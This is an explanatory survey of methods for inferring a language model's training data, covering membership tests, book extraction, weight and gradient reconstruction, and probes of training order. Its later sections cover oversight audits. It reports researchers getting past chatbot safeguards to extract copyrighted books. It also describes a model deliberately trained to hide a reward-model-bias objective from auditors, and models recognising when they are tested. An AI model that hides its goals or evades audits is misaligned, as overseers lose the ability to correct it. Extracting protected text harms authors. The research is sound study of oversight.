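A publisher can test whether a model trained on her website by generating 1,000 random strings, publishing one of them at random on the site, and keeping the other 999 secret. Later she measures the model's loss on all of them. If the model did not train on her website, the published string is no different from the others, and the chance that it has the lowest loss is one in a thousand. This false-positive rate depends only on her random draw, so it holds for any model and any training data. She can give the full list to a third party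 beforehand to prove that the draw was honest.

A writer who uses this method must plant the string before the developer collects the data, and filters may remove the string if it looks like gibberish. A single copy may affect the model too little to detect. Repeating the string on many pages helps, unless the developer removes duplicates.

She can avoid gibberish by writing two versions of each page and flipping a coin to decide which to publish. If the model trained on neither, the published version has a 50% chance of having the lower loss, so it would have the lower loss in all of ten independent pairs only once in 1,024 attempts. A watermark can use the same principle, with the random choices hidden in the wording. The contrast is weaker if the two versions are too similar, because training on one also makes the other more probable. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on text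 from a paper's LaTeX source, the log-probability of the text from its PDF rose about a third as much as that of the LaTeX text.

Tests over a whole dataset add up many faint effects. The tester compares each suspected member with a similar non-member and asks whether the average difference is above zero. If d is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, she needs roughly (2.49/d)² pairs to detect real use 80% of the time with a false-positive rate of 5%. Banaei and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the reference model:

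| Reference model | AUC for one document | d | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The published model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 0.27 | 87 |
| A run on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 0.68 | 14 |
| The near-ideal reference | 0.767 | 0.71 | 13 |

A false-positive rate of 5% is high for a public accusation. At 0.1%, the 2.49 becomes 3.93, and the near-ideal reference requires about 31 pairs, which is still few for a newspaper or publisher.

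The second row partly answers Zhang and colleagues. If a developer publishes its training recipe and data, a tester can train a reference model and measure the false-positive rate. However, Banaei and colleagues used exactly the original data, and a tester who has to guess the data would do worse.

Dataset tests also need comparable non-members. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials, although the model had trained on neither. Adding more papers would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares a suspect collection with held-out text and also assumes that the two are comparable. A novelist's unpublished drafts may not be suitable held-out text for testing her published chapters, because she didn't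 choose at random which chapters to publish and the drafts are probably less polished.

The developer can more easily supply the comparison. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers remove duplicates from the whole collection before setting aside a random part of it. Texts from that part would be valid non-members for anyone testing the rest. If no such set exists and the author planted nothing in her book before publication, the remaining option on Zhang and colleagues' list is to extract long passages of the book from the model.

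## Inferring what a model was trained on, and in what order

A membership test requires a candidate text. Without one, an investigator can try to make the model reproduce its training data, or look in its weights and activations for signs of what the data was about and when the model learned from it. Exact passages are the best evidence, but a model stores only a tiny part of its training data word for word.

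### Passages a model can reproduce

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage, and the passage is extractable if a prompt makes the model write it out. The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training text and checks whether it continues with the other 50.

Models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so one attempt to reproduce a passage may fail where another succeeds. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate the chance of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If every token had a probability of 90%, the product would still be only about 0.5%, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. They count a continuation as extractable if its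 probability is at least 0.1%. They repeat the test every ten characters through a book to measure how much of it such continuations cover.

They applied this to 200 books and 14 open models. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work. All three models trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Each figure is the share of the book covered by continuations with at least the stated probability.

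| Model | Harry Potter, 1% | Harry Potter, 50% | Sandman Slim, 1% | Sandman Slim, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For most of the 200 books, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was below 2% even at the 0.1% threshold. Only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3 were extractable. But the model has memorized a few books almost entirely, including George Orwell's *1984*.

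Calculating coverage requires a copy of the book, so the measure can't uncover an unknown text. But Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter of Harry Potter, and the model wrote out nearly the entire book.

Long passages of books can be extracted from commercial models too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get round the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. In most of their experiments, which covered 11 copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or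 less.

Models probably retain famous books so well because people copy and quote them all over the web. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that Comma, an open model, correctly produced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts when the sequence occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times. The second figure is based on only 26 prompts. For OLMo 3, another open model, the rise was much smaller, from 0.2% to 2.8%.

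### Memory or a good guess

A model can also produce a training text that it has not memorised, because the text is predictable or the prompt reveals it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens by running the same test on similar texts that the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from later entries. The model successfully continued 7.54% of the earlier passages for 10 tokens and about 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just good prediction. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

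The two groups differ in date by only a few years, but a difference in dates is also the flaw that undermined WikiMIA. If newer entries are harder to predict because they describe new events, the true share of lucky guesses is somewhat higher.

Requiring an exact match also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences were extractable word for word from the same model, compared with 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

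For single books, Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a recent one by the same author. They removed the recent book's quotations from older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest probability among the remaining passages as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1% used in the earlier study. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

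Most of that text can't be extracted in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing once. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word, or 18.7% allowing changes to up to five tokens. Only someone who already has the book can detect the rest, by calculating the probability of each passage.

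A dispute about fine-tuned models centres on the choice of measure. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that three leading models, once fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose, reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words, whereas the field's standard minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Liu and colleagues also pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, roughly 100 times the length of the book in total, and the summaries in the prompts may have given away some of the wording.

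Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. Liu and colleagues found far less overlap after fine-tuning on synthetic text, which supports the larger claim because chance matches can't easily explain all of the overlap. But a model fine-tuned on synthetic text may also write less like a novelist, and so use fewer common phrases. Running the same procedure on novels published after the models' training would show how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. Until someone does this, the figure is not a reliable estimate of how much of a book the models stored.

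### How much the weights can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small transformers can store by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits. With the trained model, specifying a string takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, and the reduction from 704 is the amount the model has stored about that string. With more strings, the total stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight.

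Their measurements support this for small models. One with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.66 per weight. Across 16 models with 16-bit weights, storage ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per weight and averaged 3.51. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per weight for a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, and describes this as a lower bound. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. The number evidently depends on the data and the training, so 3.6 is better read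 as the high end of the measured values than as a constant. Applying it to a model with 8 billion weights also means extrapolating to a model 400 times larger than the largest in the random-string tests.

Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they say take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Seven terabytes works out to less than 4 bits per token, which is plausible for compressed text but not for ordinary files, where a token of about four characters takes about 32 bits. The number of tokens is a safer basis for calculating what share of the training data the model could store. The table uses it with the two figures given earlier for the capacity of a hidden state, 3 bits per token for predictable text and 17 for arbitrary tokens.

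| Bits stored per weight | Share of 15 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each | Share at 17 bits each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.014% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.036% | 0.006% |
| 3.6 | 0.064% | 0.011% |
| 16 (every bit of a 16-bit weight) | 0.28% | 0.05% |

If text takes that many bits to store, the last row is the most the model could hold, and holding that much would leave no room for grammar or general knowledge. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. At 3.6 bits per weight, memorising 10% would leave this model about 0.02 bits for each memorised token, which would be possible only if nearly all of that text were duplicated.

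Repetition also explains why extraction rates for Wikipedia or famous books can exceed the shares in the table. A model needs to store a repeated passage only once, however many copies the training data contains. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates, the extraction rate fell as the training set grew, until it matched the rate for unseen text.

But this limit does not rule out memorizing any particular book. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs 300,000 bits, about 1/96,000 of the 8-billion-weight model's capacity. So a developer can correctly say that the model does not contain all of its training data, even though it may contain a given novel.

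### The subject of a fine-tuning

A model therefore contains no exact copy of the great majority of its training data. An investigator may still be able to recover the data's general subject, especially if the model was fine-tuned on one narrow topic and the investigator also has the version from before fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they subtract one model's middle-layer activation from the other's and average over the texts:

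δⱼ = average of (hⱼ from the fine-tuned model − hⱼ from the original)

The texts cover many subjects, and both models represent their content in much the same way, so that content largely cancels, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model applies to almost any text. The researchers use Patchscopes to turn δⱼ into a list of the tokens it makes the model favour. They also add a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about cake.

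The method was tested on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. GPT-5 received the activation results, could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models, and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% with 50 prompts but no activation results. It got most of the specific details right for 30%, compared with 1%.

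The method recovers what training changed in the model, which is usually but not always what the training texts were about. One model organism was trained only on number sequences written by a model with a preference for cats, and it acquired the same preference. The top words included *cat*, *tiger* and *kitty*, and GPT-5 correctly identified the preference from them, but it would have been wrong to infer that the training data mentioned cats.

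Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by developing a constant bias towards baking. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with those of the original model, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose. On ordinary text, the loss fell for two of the three models tested, so the bias had been making their predictions worse there.

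Mixing ordinary data into the training set removes the incentive for this. Adding one ordinary document for every ten on the narrow topic weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. For one small Llama model, the one-to-ten mixture removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. This seriously limits an investigator, because commercial fine-tuning usually mixes many tasks, and a developer could add ordinary data to hide the trace.

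### Training examples from gradients and weights

Each training step changes the weights by a gradient computed from a batch of examples. In some forms of shared training, hospitals or phone users keep their data and send only this gradient to a server. The server knows the current weights, so it can look for a batch that would produce the same gradient.

Take a layer that multiplies each token's input vector xᵢ by a matrix W. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is

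G = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ

where eᵢ describes how the loss changes with the layer's output for token i. With a single token, every row of G is a multiple of x, so the server can read off x up to its length. With more tokens, each row is a mixture of their input vectors. The server can then test every token in the vocabulary, by checking whether its first-layer input vector can be made by combining rows of G. If the batch has far fewer tokens than the vector has numbers, a token that is not in the batch will almost never pass.

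*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can also start from a random batch and adjust it until its gradient matches the shared one. For language models, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues used the combination test in *DAGER* (2024). They first found the tokens, then used the second layer's gradient to check which token sequences fitted, and recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost without error. The test stops working when the batch has more tokens than each vector has numbers, because then nearly any vector is a combination of the rows.

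The final weights of a model are much harder to work with, since they add up the effects of many steps. Haim and colleagues found an exception in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). They studied small networks that sort images into two classes. If training continues for long enough, the weights of such a network settle into a direction that satisfies

θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

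Here f is the network's output, yᵢ is the label of image i, either 1 or −1, and ∇f is the derivative of f with respect to the weights. λᵢ is above zero only for the images closest to the boundary between the classes, so those images alone determine the weights. Haim and colleagues adjusted a set of made-up images and values of λ until the two sides of the equation matched, and many of the resulting images were recognisable training images.

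This is possible because different units respond to different images. If one unit's weights mix images A and B, and another's depend only on B, comparing them isolates A. A network with no hidden units would yield only one mixture of all the images. Unlike the reversed training run of Maclaurin and colleagues, the method needs no training data, but it doesn't work for large language models. Their training usually stops long before the weights settle in this way, and a model with 8 billion weights provides only 8 billion equations, too few to determine 15 trillion training tokens.

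Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search for existing texts that could have changed a model's weights in the same way as its actual training data. Their method, SELECT, needs the weights before and after fine-tuning, θ₀ and θ_f. For each text in a public collection, it calculates the direction in which training on that text would move the weights. It then builds a set of texts whose combined direction best matches θ_f − θ₀. Choosing the texts that individually match best works badly because they tend to resemble each other.

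In the main test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on 10,000 examples and used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned model labelled. They then trained a new model on that selection. The table gives the new model's accuracy.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Types of encyclopaedia entry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
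| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selected passages were useful substitutes, but they barely resembled the real data. For the news task, the distance from the real data was 1.07 for passages chosen by SELECT and 1.11 for passages chosen at random, while a subset of the real data would have scored about 0.69. With Llama 3.2, SELECT greatly improved the new model without bringing the selected passages measurably closer to the real data. A competitor might use SELECT to copy a model's abilities, but an investigator would learn little from it about which documents the developer used.

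Morris and colleagues also mixed the true examples into the public collection and found that the results improved as the true examples' share of the collection rose from about 10% to 90%. They suggest that an attacker could locate leaked training data this way. However, a random selection would also contain more true examples as their share rose, so it would be better evidence to compare the number of true examples the method selected with the number expected from a random selection.

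### The order of training

None of these methods shows when the model learned what they find. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for that information in a model's activations. They took facts about 16,000 historical figures and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model could not recognise anyone from its pretraining. A typical example is a question about when "sjdhf" was born, with the answer "1st century BC". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each.

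Afterwards they asked the model about each alias in a form not used in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activation at the last token. They averaged these activations within each group. The six averages fell on a nearly straight line when projected onto a suitable plane, in the order in which the groups were trained on.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the horizontal axis from the first group's average to the last group's, which puts those two far apart by design. But the four groups in between also fell in the right order, and so did all six when the axis came only from the difference between the fifth and sixth groups. Four separate runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines, which the researchers take as a hint that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

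The researchers also trained linear probes on individual aliases, because averages can differ even when single cases are impossible to tell apart. A probe trained on 80% of the aliases in the first and last groups sorted the remaining 20% by group with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially early ones. Accuracy fell to chance when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together, when it had not been fine-tuned, and when the researchers shuffled the labels.

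A probe might succeed only because the model is more confident about recent facts. To test this, the researchers used a model trained in two stages and selected aliases so that those from each stage had the same distribution of six activation statistics, such as length. In a separate test, they matched seven statistics of the output, such as its uncertainty. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched data did about as well as probes trained on the same number of randomly chosen aliases. Matching on the model's confidence over longer continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. The researchers also conclude that differences in loss don't explain the result.

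Even with these controls, a probe for recency could be measuring how strongly the model remembers an alias, because a model gradually forgets what it learned earlier. Several results fit this explanation. The direction that separates aliases the model has seen from those it hasn't also puts the six groups in training order. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five moved it towards the recent end, and so did training on an old group again. An investigator who finds an alias near that end can't tell whether the model saw it recently or often.

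Neither recency nor familiarity explains one result very well. The researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, which should have made the groups equally recent and about equally familiar. A new probe still separated the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, so the model had retained some information about the original order, though not enough to date a single alias with any confidence.

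The dates are also attached to people rather than to individual documents. In another experiment, every person appeared in two training stages, with different questions in each, and the probe had to tell in which stage the model had seen a particular question. Its accuracy was only about 60%, and fell to chance after mixed training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tested whether a model could itself report the order of its training. They took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this fine-tuning. The model can therefore use the information in its own output after training on thousands of correct answers, much as a probe is trained. It is still unknown whether a model could do this without such training, or whether it uses the information in normal operation.

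The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion weights, and all the dated material came from fine-tuning. For pretraining, the best evidence comes from Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They designed a test for a developer who wants to prove that someone else's model derives from hers. She ranks her training texts once by when her model processed them and again by the probability the suspect model assigns them, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. If she shuffled her data at random and the suspect model is independent of hers, any correlation is due to chance, so she can calculate the exact probability of one at least as strong as she observed.

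Researchers tested whether the probability a model gives a text correlates with when that text appeared in pretraining. They used more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, a correlation at least as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most once in 100 million times. Later texts tended to be more probable, so pretraining order leaves a trace that survives fine-tuning.

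Each text carries very little of this trace. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 would arise by chance less than once in a billion times, yet the order would account for only 0.04% of the variation in probability between texts. Such a correlation would be strong evidence about the collection as a whole but almost none about when the model processed any one text. The developer also needs to have the texts and their order already, so the test can only confirm a known history.

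Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that an investigator could fine-tune a model in stages, find the direction in its activations that encodes the order of those stages, and use it to date what the model learned in pretraining. However, developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so most subjects appear throughout pretraining and have no single date. The method would be more likely to work if pretraining had separate phases, such as general web text followed by curated mathematics. But those phases would differ in subject as well as date, so a probe could tell them apart just by recognising mathematics.

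## Using reconstruction to oversee AI systems

Whoever runs a language model can usually record the text that goes in and out, so an overseer, such as a developer's safety team or a government institute, should ask for the logs before trying to reconstruct anything. A log is exact and takes up thousands of times less space than the hidden states. Anyone with the log and the weights can also recompute the states, apart from small rounding differences, by running the text through the model again, so there is little reason to store both.

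### Where logs fall short

Logs can be missing or disputed. Suppose a patient says that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of warfarin, but the company's log shows a different question from the one the patient remembers asking. If someone kept the hidden states from that conversation, an investigator could run the logged prompt through the model and check whether it produces the same states. But a company would rarely keep the states and lose the text. A simpler precaution is to give a third party a hash of each log as soon as the conversation ends. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The third party can use it to check that the company hasn't edited the log since, but not that the log was accurate in the first place.

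Conversation logs also don't record how a model was made. Someone who downloads an open model often gets the weights with no record of the training data, and has to rely on extraction, membership tests or activation differences. This is probably the most common case in which an overseer has no alternative to reconstruction.

If an operator saves or passes on the state of a long-running recurrent agent without the text that produced it, the overseer can't match tokens one at a time and should expect to recover themes and some single words. Two models could also exchange hidden states or cache entries instead of text, and then even a complete log would contain only numbers. If the sender computed those numbers from text, an overseer who has the sender's weights can search for that text. If the models learned to produce the vectors directly, there may never have been any text to recover. The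 overseer would then need a verbaliser, which might not work well on such vectors because it was trained on ordinary activations.

Finally, a log leaves out whatever a model concluded but didn't write down. The audits of Claude models mostly concern this case. The researchers had the full conversations and wanted to know why the model responded as it did.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an example in which a distressed user writes at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room. The model replied in Russian. The researchers had a verbaliser describe the model's activations token by token. At the word "next", well before "vodka", the description already stated that the text opened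 with Russian. At "sitting", it called the message broken English, probably translated from Russian. (The card calls this tool an activation oracle, but it wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the same case as a result of natural language autoencoders, or NLAs.)

To check this reading, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into many learned features that often correspond to single concepts. A feature for Russia also became active at "next". The researchers also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Finally, they examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

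The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" native language before the prompt gave any hint of one, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They thought someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found matching training data.

That is good evidence that the reading was broadly right, but weaker evidence that the faulty examples caused the behaviour. Training a copy of the model without those examples would test this directly. The researchers might also have found the examples without an NLA, since a developer whose model answers English prompts in Russian could search the training data for English prompts with Russian replies. The descriptions made that search an obvious one to try, but nobody has measured how much time they saved.

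A second case in the system card comes closer to recovering a particular training example. On one geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48. The problem had appeared in its training with 48 wrongly marked as correct. A description of an activation from the problem statement referred to a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. The researchers also computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, and traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. This result is consistent with both the description and the training record.

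A third case is harder to interpret. An experiment published in December 2024 involved a fictional company, Jones Foods, that wanted a model to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to the company's instructions when a prompt only shared the experiment's format. The final version did so much more rarely, but when it gave a harmless answer to such a prompt, descriptions of its activations still mentioned Jones Foods, and often December 2024. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model still associated the prompt with the experiment. However, the verbaliser was itself a fine-tuned copy of an early Opus 4.6, so it could have recognised the format and supplied the name from its own memory. Either way, the training data very probably contained material about the experiment, but it is uncertain whether the final model was representing the experiment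 at that moment.

### An audit with a known answer

Case studies don't show how often a tool fails. This is easier to measure on a model organism, such as the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective, which they then challenged teams of auditors to discover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

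Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an automated auditor. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 specially trained in two stages. The first stage used documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

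The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models; listing the habits wasn't enough.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, used the NLA to read the activations across the reply, and found this described as a known bias of reward models.

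The benefit depended on what else the auditor had. NLAs also raised the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data. They didn't help when it could search only the pretraining data, because it usually looked for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. Conversation is already fairly good at finding such habits. An agent that Anthropic built in 2025 held hundreds of probing conversations at once and uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

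The researchers' prior knowledge probably made the task easier. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer produced references to individual biases but never to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and would have to train several NLAs or risk missing the answer.

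The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the target was trained on, since the knowledge came from the target's training either way. But it does matter if she wants to claim that the target was using that knowledge when it wrote a particular recipe.

The scoring also calls for some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading rules until the model's grades agreed with theirs, and then kept the same rules for all runs. They had added a rule that gives credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the older rules undervalued it. The new rule is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence NLAs produce, so grading by people outside the project would make the comparison more convincing.

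### What it costs, and who has checked

For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement-learning stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs too compute-intensive to run on every token while a model is in training. Probes and sparse autoencoders need little enough compute that they might be usable for this. An overseer could run a probe on everything and use the verbaliser only on the few conversations the probe flags.

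The checks in the Opus 4.6 cases used different methods from the verbaliser, but Anthropic's own researchers carried them out, and outsiders can't inspect the model's weights or training data. The outside testers named in the system card tested the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version over three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception and similar risks, received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January. It gave no formal assessment, because the model's output so often included remarks about being tested that useful experiments would have taken much longer.

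Outsiders can at least test the method on other models. Anthropic has released code and trained NLAs for several open models, as well as an open version of the deliberately misaligned model from the auditing game. Others have studied the released NLAs and found some weaknesses, such as a reconstructor whose output barely changes when a claim is changed.

### Has the model seen the test?

An overseer who relies on a test score needs to know whether the model trained on the test, a problem developers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated a popular set of 500 programming tasks taken from bugs in public software projects. For each task, GPT-5 received the description and the original programmer's fix. It then had 15 turns to get three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal details they could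 know only from training. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given them the answer. People reviewed the strongest examples.

All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's text and the exact correction when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and it returned the original condition almost word for word. This example is less convincing because a good programmer might write much the same line from that hint. Tasks newer than the models would be a useful control here too.

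OpenAI also found evidence in tasks whose hidden tests check details that the description never mentions. A model can hardly pass these tests without having seen the fix or related documentation, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called *edit_only*, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found much less contamination. A benchmark with little contamination can still be a poor measure, however, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

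Looking for exact wording misses some contamination. *LogitTrace* (2025) distinguishes explicit contamination, where the training text closely resembles the test item, from implicit contamination, which persists through rewording or translation. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used linear probes to test whether activations reveal familiarity that doesn't show in a model's output, and found no reliable trace.

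As with membership tests, differences in wording can produce a false result, so Braun compared the probe with a text-only classifier and subtracted a baseline measured on groups of texts the model hadn't seen. The best test case was a 1.4-billion-weight model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by putting a random part of a test of physical common sense into its training data. Because the part was random, the remaining items were a fair comparison. The table gives the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance. The last column allows for uncertainty in the baseline.

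| Copies of each item in training | Text the probe could use | Baseline treated as exact | Baseline uncertainty included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |

Only one result looked significant at first, and it came from the model with fewer copies, whereas a real effect should be stronger with more copies. The result was no longer significant once Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline. So a probe found no trace even after 50 copies. Braun warns that there could still be a trace that isn't linear or that appears at another position in the text.

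On SWE-bench Verified, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Some descriptions included the benchmark's name. But a model can recognise a benchmark's format without having seen the answers, so this isn't evidence of the kind of contamination that would inflate a score.

For now, output tests are more useful than activations here. Braun considers one by Oren and colleagues the most statistically careful. If a benchmark's items have no natural order, a model that hasn't seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. A tester can therefore compare the published order with random shuffles, much as a publisher compares a planted string with the ones she kept secret. This works only if the model trained on the file in that order, and it can't detect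 items that appeared in training separately or reworded. Benchmark authors could make later checks much easier by holding back a random subset of the items when they publish the rest.

### Checking a developer's account of the training data

A regulator may want to verify a developer's claim that a model learned only from certain data. One way is to have the developer keep evidence during training. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, together with the data used between them. A verifier then reruns the training between some of the checkpoints. They designed it to prove ownership of a model, and other researchers soon found ways to forge the record.

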